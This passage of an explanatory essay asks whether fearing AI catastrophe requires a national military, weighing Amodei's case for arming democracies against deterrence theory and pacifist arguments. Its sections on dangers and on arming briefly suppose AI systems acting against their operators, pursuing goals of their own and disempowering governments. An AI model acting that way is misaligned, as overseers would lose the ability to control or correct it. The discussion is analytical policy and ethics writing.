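# Pacifism, military restraint and AI risk: whether taking the danger seriously requires a national defence establishment

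## The question and the ideas it depends on

Pacifism is a commitment to peace that rejects either all war or war as states actually wage it, and it has old religious roots. Concern about AI risk is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. This view is much newer and comes mostly from computer scientists and philosophers. Governments are buying AI for their armed forces, so people who fear the technology have to decide whether they want their own government to do the same, or to have armed forces at all.

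Each side in this argument accuses the other of inconsistency. The first charge is that anyone who believes AI is this dangerous cannot consistently leave their country undefended. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a version of this charge in February 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to lift limits on what the military may do with its models. Michael accused Amodei of being "OK putting our nation's safety at risk" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Legislators hear a blunter form, which an article in the law and policy journal Just Security sums up as "a vote against AI is a vote for authoritarianism". The article disputes the assumptions behind that message.

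The second charge is that if you believe AI is this dangerous, you cannot contribute to an AI arms race. In Thing of Things' *Quaker Peace Testimony*, a Quaker writer lists "Running reckless risks with AI because what if The Enemy gets it first" among the kinds of violence a pacifist should oppose. In *The implicated scientist*, the AI researchers Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that competition between powerful states over AI weapons threatens to cause more deaths and widen the gap in power and wealth.

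Amodei is open to both charges. According to The Decoder, he argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. Michael sees that exception as a danger to the country, while a pacifist would object to the rule itself.

### What "consistent" means

Two beliefs are consistent when both can be true. "Advanced AI could kill everyone" and "war is always wrong" are clearly consistent in this sense, since one is a forecast and the other a moral judgement. A belief and a policy are consistent when someone who holds the belief could reasonably choose the policy while acting on their own aims and principles. Both charges depend on this second test, which is harder to pass.

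Both accusers assume that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that anyone who believes this should support measures that make the catastrophe much less likely, unless those measures are wrong in themselves. The first accuser adds that armed strength makes the catastrophe less likely, and the second adds that arming makes it more likely. Each charge depends on its added premise, which is a claim about how the world works. Someone who fears AI and doubts that armies help may therefore be mistaken about armies, but is not being inconsistent.

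An absolute pacifist can avoid the conclusion in a different way, by appealing to the exception "unless those measures are wrong in themselves". They can grant that an army would lower the risk and still refuse to have one. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to accept the consequences, including defeat.

The investor Marc Andreessen said that everyone who once wanted government control of AI now opposed it, because AI safety advocates were siding with Anthropic against the Pentagon. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) replied in March 2026 that a person can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. Andreessen's accusation reduces many questions to a single scale from more government to less, and asking whether someone is for or against defence reduces them in the same way.

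### Four things that people run together

The first idea is opposition to all war. Absolute pacifism is the view that war is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* cites Michael Allen Fox, who accepts that his view rules out even military action to protect people from systematic abuse of their rights. Contingent pacifism is the view that a just war is possible in principle, but that wars as states actually fight them do not meet the conditions. A common reason is that aerial bombardment kills too many civilians. The encyclopedia also applies the label to opposition to a single war or military policy. Bertrand Russell considered himself a pacifist and held that very few wars are worth fighting, but he supported the war against Nazi Germany.

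A standing military establishment is a permanent, professional armed force that a state keeps up in peacetime, along with its budget, industry and command. Military abolitionism is the view that a state should not have one, even if some wars are just. An abolitionist might expect citizens to take up arms in an emergency, or might think the establishment itself makes war more likely. Many politicians who vote against defence budgets do not go this far. The encyclopedia calls them "political pacifists", people who resist military spending for reasons such as budget priorities, without objecting to war on principle.

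Restraint means deliberately giving up a military capability, or a use of it, that one could have. A state can give up particular weapons and still keep a large army. States with powerful armed forces have signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example. The peace scholar David Cortright rejects nuclear war absolutely but allows other force, under strict conditions, for self-defence and the protection of the innocent. In the AI debate, the weapon usually proposed for restraint is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.

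Refusing to take part is a decision about one's own conduct, so a conscientious objector may decline to fight without condemning those who do. The Quaker writer quoted above has a close friend who works for the US Department of War and has never urged that friend to quit. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia raise the question of personal responsibility for scientists whose work ends up in weapons. Companies can refuse too. Wiblin recounts that Anthropic held a Pentagon contract while ruling out mass domestic surveillance and letting an AI decide to kill on its own.

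People can combine these views freely. An engineer can turn down weapons work and vote for a bigger defence budget, and a general can favour a ban on autonomous weapons. The first charge applies most strongly to people who want no army. It barely applies to the engineer, whose refusal does not settle the state's policy, and would do so only if refusals became so common that the state could not arm itself.

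### The dangers, and what an army could do about them

People who fear AI fear different things, and an army bears on some of them much more than on others.

Misuse by small groups is the danger that a few people will use AI to make a pathogen, for example, or to break into the systems that run a power grid. An army can do little about this, because such a group has no territory to threaten, may not care whether it survives, and may leave no trace of who it was. Police, intelligence services and public health agencies do most of the work of preventing and responding to such attacks, along with the companies that decide who gets access to the most capable models. Military cyber units can help defend networks, but civilian agencies could do that too.

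Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop. It can begin in a friendly laboratory as easily as in a hostile one. Armed force cannot prevent an error at home, so it matters here chiefly through its effect on other states. A state could use it to threaten a reckless foreign project or to back an agreement to slow down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, mentions that states might deliberately build data centres open to attack, so that each could attack the others' if the agreement broke down. A military can also increase the danger by hurrying AI development or by giving weapons to systems that nobody fully understands.

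Seizure of power is the danger that a state or a company uses AI to become too powerful to challenge. An army is the obvious protection against a foreign conqueror, but a government may also use its army to seize power at home. The Decoder reports that the first of the four technologies of repression Amodei lists is a swarm of fully autonomous weapons. A company could in theory become a rival to the state. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whose argument Wiblin sets out and criticises, reasons that if AI resembles nuclear weapons, its makers are building a power base that could compete with the US military, and that no government will tolerate this.

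Armies exist to deal with war between states, but they can also cause it. AI might make war faster. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre says he expects the quickest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberwarfare, because physical logistics do not slow it down.

How much fear of AI should count in favour of an army depends on which danger a person fears. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics has little reason to change their mind about defence spending, but someone who expects an autocracy to use AI for conquest has a strong reason to. Loss of control over AI is the contested case, because force might help against it but preparing to use force may also help cause it.

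### Deterrence, the security dilemma and decisive strategic advantage

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gain. Suppose an attacker would win territory it values at 100, has a one-in-two chance of success, and expects to lose 60 in men and money whether or not it succeeds. Its expected gain is 50 and its expected loss is 60, so a calculating attacker would hold back. The defender can deter it by lowering its chance of success, for instance with better fortifications, or by raising its expected losses with a threat to retaliate. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union relied heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Deterrence depends on will as well as capability. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes deterring an adversary as positioning forces and "demonstrating the will to use them".

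Deterrence works only on an opponent who weighs the consequences and whom the defender can identify, so it does little to prevent accidents or attacks by anonymous terrorists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pacifists object that a peace based on mutual fear is only a truce, because the hostile intentions remain.

In a security dilemma, one state's measures for its own defence make others less secure, so they arm too. For example, a state might build an AI system to find weaknesses in its own military networks before an enemy does. The same system can find weaknesses in a neighbour's networks. The neighbour can see this capability but not the intention behind it, so it builds a system of its own. Both states may have wanted only safety, but each now faces a rival that could cripple it.

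Carlsmith uses an invented example to show that whether a country should rush to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it, 60 per cent if a less careful rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither side rushes. If you are sure the rival will rush, rushing lowers the risk by ten points and leaves your side in charge if humanity survives. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk by forty points. Each side's best move is therefore to copy the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they trust one another but settle for a hare if they expect desertion. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith's serious caveat is that a government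 which does not believe in the danger will rush in any case.

The phrase "arms race" can mislead. Scharre disputes it as a description of spending, since AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He describes an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can absorb the technology. This kind of competition costs less, but the security dilemma remains because a rival's fear depends on what the systems can do and hardly at all on what they cost.

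Decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Keeping it is the harder part. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union, and it lost its monopoly when the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. Some people think AI could produce a lasting lead, because a state with better AI could use it to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. If they are right, coming second might be permanent. That would make the security dilemma much worse and give a state that sees itself falling behind a motive for preventive war, a war begun now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

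### Prudent risk

Supporters and opponents of arming both call their choice prudent. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) defined prudent risk as "deliberate exposure to potential injury or loss" by a commander who judges the gain for the mission to be worth it. The Army distinguished this from gambling, which it described as staking success on a single event without considering the hazard to the force if things go wrong. It also told commanders to look for opportunities instead of merely preventing defeat, even where preventing defeat seemed safer, so the prudent choice in this sense is not always the most cautious one.

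The Army withdrew the term in the 2019 edition of the same manual but kept the idea under the heading "risk acceptance". That edition describes a gamble as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* still lists "accept prudent risk" among its principles.

The concept fits the AI question only in part. A commander accepts losses to a force whose members serve under orders, for a mission set by a higher authority, and some army normally survives if the judgement is wrong. A government that risks human extinction does so on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and it cannot try again. The demand for an honest estimate before anyone accepts the risk still applies. In a 2026 memo to American commanders, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, the Pentagon held that "the risks of not moving fast enough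 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. That ranking may be defensible, but the quoted sentence gives no estimate of either risk, and the Army's own standard requires one to distinguish a prudent risk from a gamble.

### The positions

Some of the positions below overlap. A person can combine personal refusal with almost any of the others, and a government could adopt armed restraint and still keep the option of using force against a dangerous AI project.

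| Position | View of war and armies | What its holders would have a state do |
|---|---|---|
| Arming with AI | Some wars are just, and falling behind a hostile power is the greater danger | Keep a standing military and adopt military AI quickly |
| Armed restraint | An army is necessary, but some capabilities are not worth having | Keep the army and forgo such things as autonomous weapons, alone or by treaty |
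| Force as a safeguard | Dangerous AI projects may themselves be legitimate targets | Keep forces that can threaten or disable such projects abroad |
| Military abolitionism | Some wars may be just, but a permanent establishment does more harm than good | Disband the standing military and rely on police, allies, treaties or citizens' defence |
| Contingent pacifism | A just war is possible in principle, but not as states now fight | Stay out of war under present conditions and put the effort into agreements |
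| Absolute pacifism | War is always wrong | Renounce war and meet aggression with nonviolent resistance |
| Personal refusal | No general view required | Let individuals and companies decline military work |

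## The case that AI risk requires democracies to arm

Dario Amodei has written the fullest recent argument that someone who fears AI cannot leave their country undefended. He set it out in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, and developed it further that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the first essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. One of those remedies is to supply democracies with military AI.

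Both essays concern what Amodei calls powerful AI: a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His image for it is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it might be only one or two years away, though he allowed that it could take considerably longer. He does not number his premises, but the argument has this shape:

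1. Powerful AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any state.
2. Autocracies will build it if they can get the chips, and nobody has a way of making them stop.
3. An autocracy that had it could repress its own people permanently and, if it was far enough ahead, could dominate or conquer other countries.
4. Only a state with comparably powerful AI could resist such an autocracy.
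5. Democracies should therefore stay ahead in AI and arm themselves with it, within limits that keep them from becoming like their adversaries.

In June Amodei proposed a foreign policy based on this conclusion. Democracies would form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other and make sure that together they had enough AI-led cyberdefence, drones, automated manufacturing, classified computing power and intelligence. Members would have to renounce AI-powered repression. He hopes that the whole world will eventually join, and he expects the coalition to contain the regimes that stay outside.

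This argument doesn't require every democracy to have its own army. The coalition as a whole has to produce enough military power, so a small member could in principle contribute money, factories or researchers instead. If the argument works, it shows that some democracies need arms, but showing that a particular country does would take further reasoning.

### Military power

Amodei supports his first premise with arithmetic. A state with 100 million AI geniuses could put 10 million each on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million left. He concludes that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

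He gives no calculation behind the three years. The Marines would win because factories had already made their rifles, and a lead in AI likewise becomes a military lead only when the better weapons exist in quantity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), describes a view on which AI brings important military gains but strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of key weapons such as drones. Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up manufacturing as well as design. It probably would, but mines, machine tools and power stations take time to build, and three years is a short time to re-equip an army. The premise looks safest for cyberwarfare, because better weapons there don't have to be made in factories.

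### Nuclear-armed rivals

China, the country Amodei worries about most, has nuclear weapons, and so does the United States. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. The security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, that states have found it hard to impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals for as long as second-strike capability has existed. If AI leaves that capability intact, a nuclear-armed democracy could fall behind in AI without facing conquest, and the case for staying ahead whatever the consequences would be much weaker.

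Some people think AI will undermine nuclear deterrents. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, says that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states this assumption most openly. He claims, in passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of a few months might be enough. This assumes that AI is by then speeding up its own development. In that case, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the leader could interfere with rivals' projects and build an economic and eventually a military advantage.

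Amodei is more cautious. He is not sure that the nuclear deterrent would hold, because powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear weapons systems, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also worries that a state might take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response seemed appropriate, or might send a drone swarm and bet that the defender would rather lose than start a nuclear war. He accepts that all of this may prove infeasible, but says the stakes are too high to rely on that.

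A disarming strike would be very hard to carry out because, as Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. If the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of success against each of the three, and those chances were independent, the chance of succeeding against all of them would be about 86 per cent, leaving roughly a one-in-seven risk of devastating retaliation. Pimpale still thinks AI-assisted research could make such a strike practical, and in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) he argues that a large lead in AI could end the long period in which no nuclear power could disarm another.

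Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, summarises their view that deterrence survives even if only 5 per cent of an arsenal does. That would be 20 of 400 warheads, and few governments would accept losing 20 cities to win a war. They also argue that nobody can rehearse a first strike or a malware attack on the real target, so an attacker could hardly ever be confident enough to try. AI does not help a missile reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. They do not dismiss the possibility of a cyberattack on the networks that link leaders to their weapons, which they consider the most plausible way to undermine deterrence.

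There are also reasons to doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country still using today's systems but not over a competitor only slightly behind, and that a big enough lead may be hard to establish. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

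Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military, take the possibility seriously without predicting it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example, a cyberattack that disables the enemy's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own, is narrower than Aschenbrenner's claim because it would not disable the enemy's nuclear missiles.

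Nuclear forces change slowly, which helps Amodei's case. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) draws attention to this slowness and finds that deterrence remains viable in some scenarios and fails in others. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up science, an attacker could find new weaknesses faster than a defender could fix them. But an attacker who needed new submarine-hunting equipment would also face long delays, so cyberattack is again the most likely quick route.

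The sceptics have the stronger argument about a disarming strike, mainly because an attacker would need near certainty of success and could not test the plan. Their reasoning is much weaker against Amodei's other worries, the gradual takeover and the called bluff, because neither requires destroying any warheads. The evidence on all these questions is thin. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of AGI on US-China competition has had comparatively little rigorous study.

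Amodei's argument also faces a difficulty whether or not a lead in AI can overcome a nuclear arsenal. If it cannot, democracies that have an arsenal, or an ally with one, have less need to hurry. If it can, a democratic lead would threaten China's deterrent just as a Chinese lead would threaten America's, and China would have a motive for preventive war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, raise the related danger that a country expecting AGI to let it prevail over all others will be tempted to strike first.

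Believing that AI will give a decisive advantage may be dangerous even if the belief is false. In a model that RAND built to compare strategies, a state decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, so a government that overestimates the benefits can race for an advantage that does not exist. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, conclude that an all-out race driven by such expectations poses serious risks to the United States itself. They would rather make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, much as both superpowers came to protect their nuclear forces during the Cold War. This is still a defence policy, but it requires much less than staying ahead.

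The historical comparison people choose affects whether they conclude that democracies must arm. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the race for the first atomic bomb mattered because a wartime enemy might have won it, but that it was less clear during the Cold War whether coming second or even fourth mattered. Whether AI resembles the wartime race depends on whether it will be a "super weapon" and whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle.

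### What autocracies would do

Amodei wrote in January that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that he saw no enforcement mechanism that could change their minds. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where he thinks global restraint has some chance because dictators do not want mass bioterrorism either.

Dictators do not want to lose control of an AI system either. IAPS notes that a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. The shared interest that gives Amodei some hope about biological weapons therefore also applies to loss of control. He would presumably answer that AI is worth far more to a government than a plague is, so the temptation to cheat is greater. That is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how Chinese leaders weigh the danger, for which neither essay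 offers much evidence.

His own remedy also complicates the premise. He says denying China chips and chip-making equipment is perhaps the most important single action available, because China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Customs officers and trade ministries can do this without soldiers, so even someone who wanted no army could support it, and the better it works, the less urgent it is to arm. The drawback is that a rival is likely to see a blockade of its most important industry as hostile.

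The argument about repression is that autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI systems would let a ruler do without them. Drones could follow every citizen, surveillance systems could list everyone who disagrees with the government, and chatbots could spend years shaping a person's opinions. Amodei points out that China has already used AI surveillance in repressing the Uyghurs. Saying that such repression would be permanent is a stronger claim, and in June he wrote "potentially permanent". Regimes also fall because the people at the top quarrel, and tighter surveillance of ordinary citizens would not obviously prevent that.

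Arming democracies could stop an invasion, but it would do little about repression inside other countries. This is one reason Amodei asks for more than defence. He wants a coalition with "predominance" in powerful AI, able to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he supports using democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from inside.

Amodei's premises support parity with autocracies more easily than predominance over them. If only comparable AI can resist powerful AI, democracies need comparable AI. His argument that they need to be ahead relies on the idea that each generation of AI will help build the next, so that whoever leads may gain a permanent advantage. Someone who doubts this could accept everything else he says about autocracies and still favour only parity, which would frighten rivals less.

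### "AI for democracy"

The US National Security Commission on AI made this argument before Amodei published his essays. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission wrote that defending against AI-capable adversaries "without employing AI is an invitation to disaster". Defence start-ups and their investors took up the theme. The German company Helsing describes its mission as "artificial intelligence to serve our democracies", and the venture capitalist David Ulevitch told an interviewer that democracy "demands a sword".

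Just Security published its attack on this reasoning in about 2023. The article identifies three assumptions behind it:

- AI will be a decisive factor in a war between closely matched powers.
- AI allows a more ethical kind of war.
- A democracy can easily deal with the threat that military AI poses to itself.

The article found hardly any evidence that AI wins wars. Armed forces had invested in machine learning for more than a decade without adopting it widely in combat. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had suggested that software was giving Ukraine an edge, but had published no figures. The article also disputed the commission's idea that only AI can defeat AI. An opponent could destroy the communication networks that AI depends on, fool computer vision with camouflage, or use tactics missing from the training data. Russia's most effective defence against Ukrainian drones was jamming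 their radio signals.

This evidence counts more against the companies' claims of the time than against Amodei's forecast, which concerns much more capable systems. He expects AI research to make drones harder to jam, and he argues that countermeasures in general will need AI of similar power. But the article's examples show that the weaker side can sometimes regain ground cheaply, which the comparison with Marines and swordsmen leaves out.

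Amodei's argument does not depend on the assumption about ethical war. Just Security argues that armed forces have to trade safety against usefulness, because a predictable system is less powerful and one that needs human approval for everything cannot work at machine speed. A war fought with thousands of autonomous drones, backed by huge numbers of bombs and missiles, would be messy and dangerous for civilians. Amodei does not claim that AI will make war cleaner. He calls autonomous weapons dangerous in anyone's hands and wants great caution about using them.

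The third assumption, about a democracy's ability to protect itself, is harder for him. He agrees that the danger is real, and compares a democracy's armed strength to an immune system, which the body needs but which can attack the body. He would rule out using military AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he proposes separate rules for autonomous weapons on home soil. He worries especially about a weapon that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation.

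Amodei and Just Security disagree about whether safeguards can arrive in time. The Just Security article describes democracy as slow by design and points to a Pentagon plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, much faster than the department's usual cautious process. Amodei's June essay supports this objection by complaining that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses. Because the armed forces can buy weapons faster than Congress can pass laws to restrain them, a government that followed his advice at its normal pace might get the weapons years before the limits, and he does not recommend the weapons without the limits.

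### The charge of nationalism

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The article argues that "autocratic" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether it is aggressive. It judges that the United States has the far worse record of aggression this century, and asks why anyone should trust it with the most dangerous weapons. It also says he ignores the security dilemma. His call for an "entente" of democracies reminds the writer of the alliances before 1914, when a local incident grew into a world war because each side's allies joined in.

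Amodei anticipated part of this. He wrote that he bore China no animus and had singled it out because it combines skill in AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He also ranked democracies second on his list of actors to worry about, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. A defender could add that a state that has been peaceful while conquest was difficult may behave differently once AI has made it easy, and that a government with no voters or courts to restrain it can change course quickly.

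That reply has some force, but it applies to the United States as well. If easy conquest tempts governments, it tempts elected ones too, and elections have not stopped democracies from invading other countries. The distinction between autocratic and aggressive governments seriously weakens the claim that China's internal repression makes it a military threat. It is a weaker objection to the claim that no single government should be far ahead, but that claim differs from Amodei's position and favours parity.

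Critics suspect self-interest too. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies began using the race with China to fend off regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Amodei's company sells AI to the US defence and intelligence services, so he gains if governments accept his argument. But he has also asked for binding safety tests on the most advanced models and for government power to block their release, so he does not fit the pattern exactly. A commercial motive is a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but it does not affect whether the premises are true.

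### Which dangers the argument covers

The argument applies most directly to the risk of conquest by a foreign autocracy. If such a state is going to have powerful AI and the will to use it abroad, the countries it threatens will be safer with comparable means of defence. Most critics of racing do not deny that such a conquest would be terrible, but they dispute how likely it is or what would prevent it.

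The case for arming democracies does not cover small groups who use AI to make a pathogen, a danger that armies can do little about. To reduce that danger, Amodei proposes safety rules for AI companies and medical defences.

Arming may make loss of control more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a government's strategy of using them to gain a decisive advantage may be fundamentally flawed, because it would not control the systems it had built. Amodei admits a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. His solution is to deny chips to autocracies, which would give democracies a few extra years to build AI more carefully.

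Amodei wants democracies to use their lead in AI both for military advantage and for time to work on safety. If overwhelming military superiority takes a three-year lead, a democracy that spends two of those years on safety gives up much of its advantage. Amodei thinks democracies could slow down slightly and still be comfortably ahead. How much safety that would add depends on how hard the technical problem is, which nobody knows yet.

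War between nuclear powers may also become more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Several nations have given assurances that they will not hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, but a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces. The paper concedes that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational, which could instead make war less likely.

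Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. People who share Amodei's fears could therefore support securing their country's nuclear deterrent, which is less provocative than seeking predominance. Amodei himself says nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure against powerful AI, although he warns that nobody knows which defences would work. Such measures would protect a country against the worst outcome he describes without threatening anyone else's ability to retaliate.

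## The pacifist case and its limits

Amodei's case for arming democracies assumes that a democracy may fight with the weapons it builds. Pacifists deny this, and many would still deny it if all his forecasts came true, because they object to what war does to the people it kills. An absolute pacifist can accept any forecast about AI without changing their mind, but a contingent pacifist's view depends on facts about war that AI might change.

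### Absolute pacifism

In the ethics of war, a person is liable to attack if, through their own actions, they have lost their ordinary right not to be attacked. A gunman firing into a crowd is liable, unlike the people in the crowd. War kills both people who are liable and people who are not. The strictest pacifists say that nobody ever loses the right to life, not even the gunman.

This view depends on a sharp difference between doing something terrible and failing to prevent it. Michael Allen Fox, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that people should not use immoral actions to stop other immoral actions, even ones that may be much worse. Religious pacifists can add that God will eventually put right what their refusal to fight leaves undone. Secular pacifists have to defend the rule without that assurance.

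Jeff McMahan argues in *Pacifism and Moral Theory* (2010) that someone who condemns every possible war seems to need a ban on all intentional killing, even in self-defence. If each of us may kill an attacker in self-defence, then enough citizens of one country doing so at the same time would be fighting a war. Some pacifists accept the ban and say it is better to die than to kill. Others reply that war differs in kind from personal defence because it kills people in masses, regardless of what each of them has done. That describes most real wars, but this reply does not rule out a war in which defenders kill only the soldiers attacking them, so it supports contingent pacifism better than absolute pacifism.

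### Contingent pacifism

McMahan thinks the most plausible form of pacifism starts from the rule that it is wrong to knowingly kill an innocent person unless the alternative is vastly worse. Modern armies fight in populated areas with highly destructive weapons, so they foreseeably kill many innocent people. Contingent pacifists conclude that in real wars the alternative is not bad enough to justify these deaths.

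The argument becomes stronger if, as some contingent pacifists claim, most soldiers are innocent too, even on the side that is in the wrong. Many are conscripts, and peacetime volunteers face punishment if they refuse to fight once a war starts. They see little of the evidence, their governments sometimes lie to them, and even specialists disagree about which wars are just. If these excuses remove all blame, and only blameworthy people are liable to attack, then an army defending its country against invasion is mostly killing innocent people.

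McMahan rejects this step. Very few of the German soldiers who invaded Poland, or the Iraqi soldiers who invaded Kuwait, refused to fight, and he infers that most made no serious effort to find out whether they were in the right. Many Americans who believed the Vietnam War was wrong let the army conscript them when they could have gone to Canada or to prison. He also argues that a person can be liable without being blameworthy. If a villain forces someone at gunpoint to try to kill you, that person may be blameless, but you are still allowed to defend yourself, because they chose to kill rather than die. This seems right, and it means that contingent pacifists have to base their case mainly on the deaths of civilians.

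Pacifists can also appeal to doubt about whether a war's cause is just. Larry May derives contingent pacifism from just war theory, the tradition that sets conditions a war must meet to be right. McMahan, citing May, argues that however good the evidence for a war, there is some chance that it lacks a just cause, in which case everyone on the other side is innocent, including the soldiers. A government that goes to war 90 per cent sure that its cause is just accepts a one-in-ten chance that all its killing is wrongful.

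### Caplan's argument from uncertainty

The economist Bryan Caplan makes an argument for pacifism that needs very little moral theory. He set it out on Econlib (2010), and the Libertarian Institute quotes a shorter version from his book *How Evil Are Politicians?*. It has three premises:

1. The short-run costs of war are clearly awful.
2. The long-run benefits of war are highly uncertain.
3. A war is morally right only if its expected long-run benefits substantially exceed its short-run costs.

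Caplan supports the first premise with an economist's value of five million dollars per life, at which 200,000 deaths cost a trillion dollars. For the second, he cites Philip Tetlock's finding that foreign policy experts are much more certain of their predictions than they should be. The third comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about murdering one person and using the organs to save five, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong. Caplan infers that a war must save more than five innocent lives for each one it takes, and says he thinks the ratio should be much higher, in a passage that the blog Broncobilli (2016) reposted.

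Uncertainty makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a war will kill 100,000 innocent people. If it must save more than five people for each innocent person it kills, it must save more than 500,000. If it has only a one-in-four chance of working, success would have to save more than two million. Few governments could honestly claim to know that a war would pass this test when they decide to fight.

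Caplan does not object to self-defence, but he thinks it is virtually impossible to fight a war of self-defence because armies almost always recklessly endanger bystanders. He says we would jail a policeman who fought crime that way. He also admits he would break his pacifist principles in some conceivable circumstances.

A critic in Econlib's *Engage Pacifism* (2011) objects that Caplan treats doing nothing as the default. Refusing to fight also causes long-run harm, and anyone who sees no moral difference between acting and standing by will want to compare that harm directly with the harm of fighting. Caplan's organ case suggests that most people do see a difference. The critic has to explain why they are wrong about that case, or why it doesn't apply to war.

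*Caplan's Pacifism* (anotherpanacea, 2011) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's reply that pacifism might have served England better in 1914 but probably not in 1939, and that Switzerland has done well by being ready to fight. The 1939 example seriously weakens any claim that pacifism is always the best policy. Caplan could still defend it as a rule for governments that cannot tell in advance which kind of war they face, but that defence would depend on how often each kind occurs. Switzerland raises a different difficulty, because a country that deters an attack may save lives without killing anyone, but only if it is willing to fight, which a committed pacifist is not.

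### McMahan's objection

McMahan traces contingent pacifism to two positions in moral theory, one of which is the belief, shared by many philosophers, that intention does not affect whether an act is permissible. On that view, a pilot who knows that a raid on a factory will kill ten people living nearby is in the same moral position as one who kills ten people to terrorise a city. If we allow the factory raid because it saves fifty others, we also have to allow a terror raid that would save fifty.

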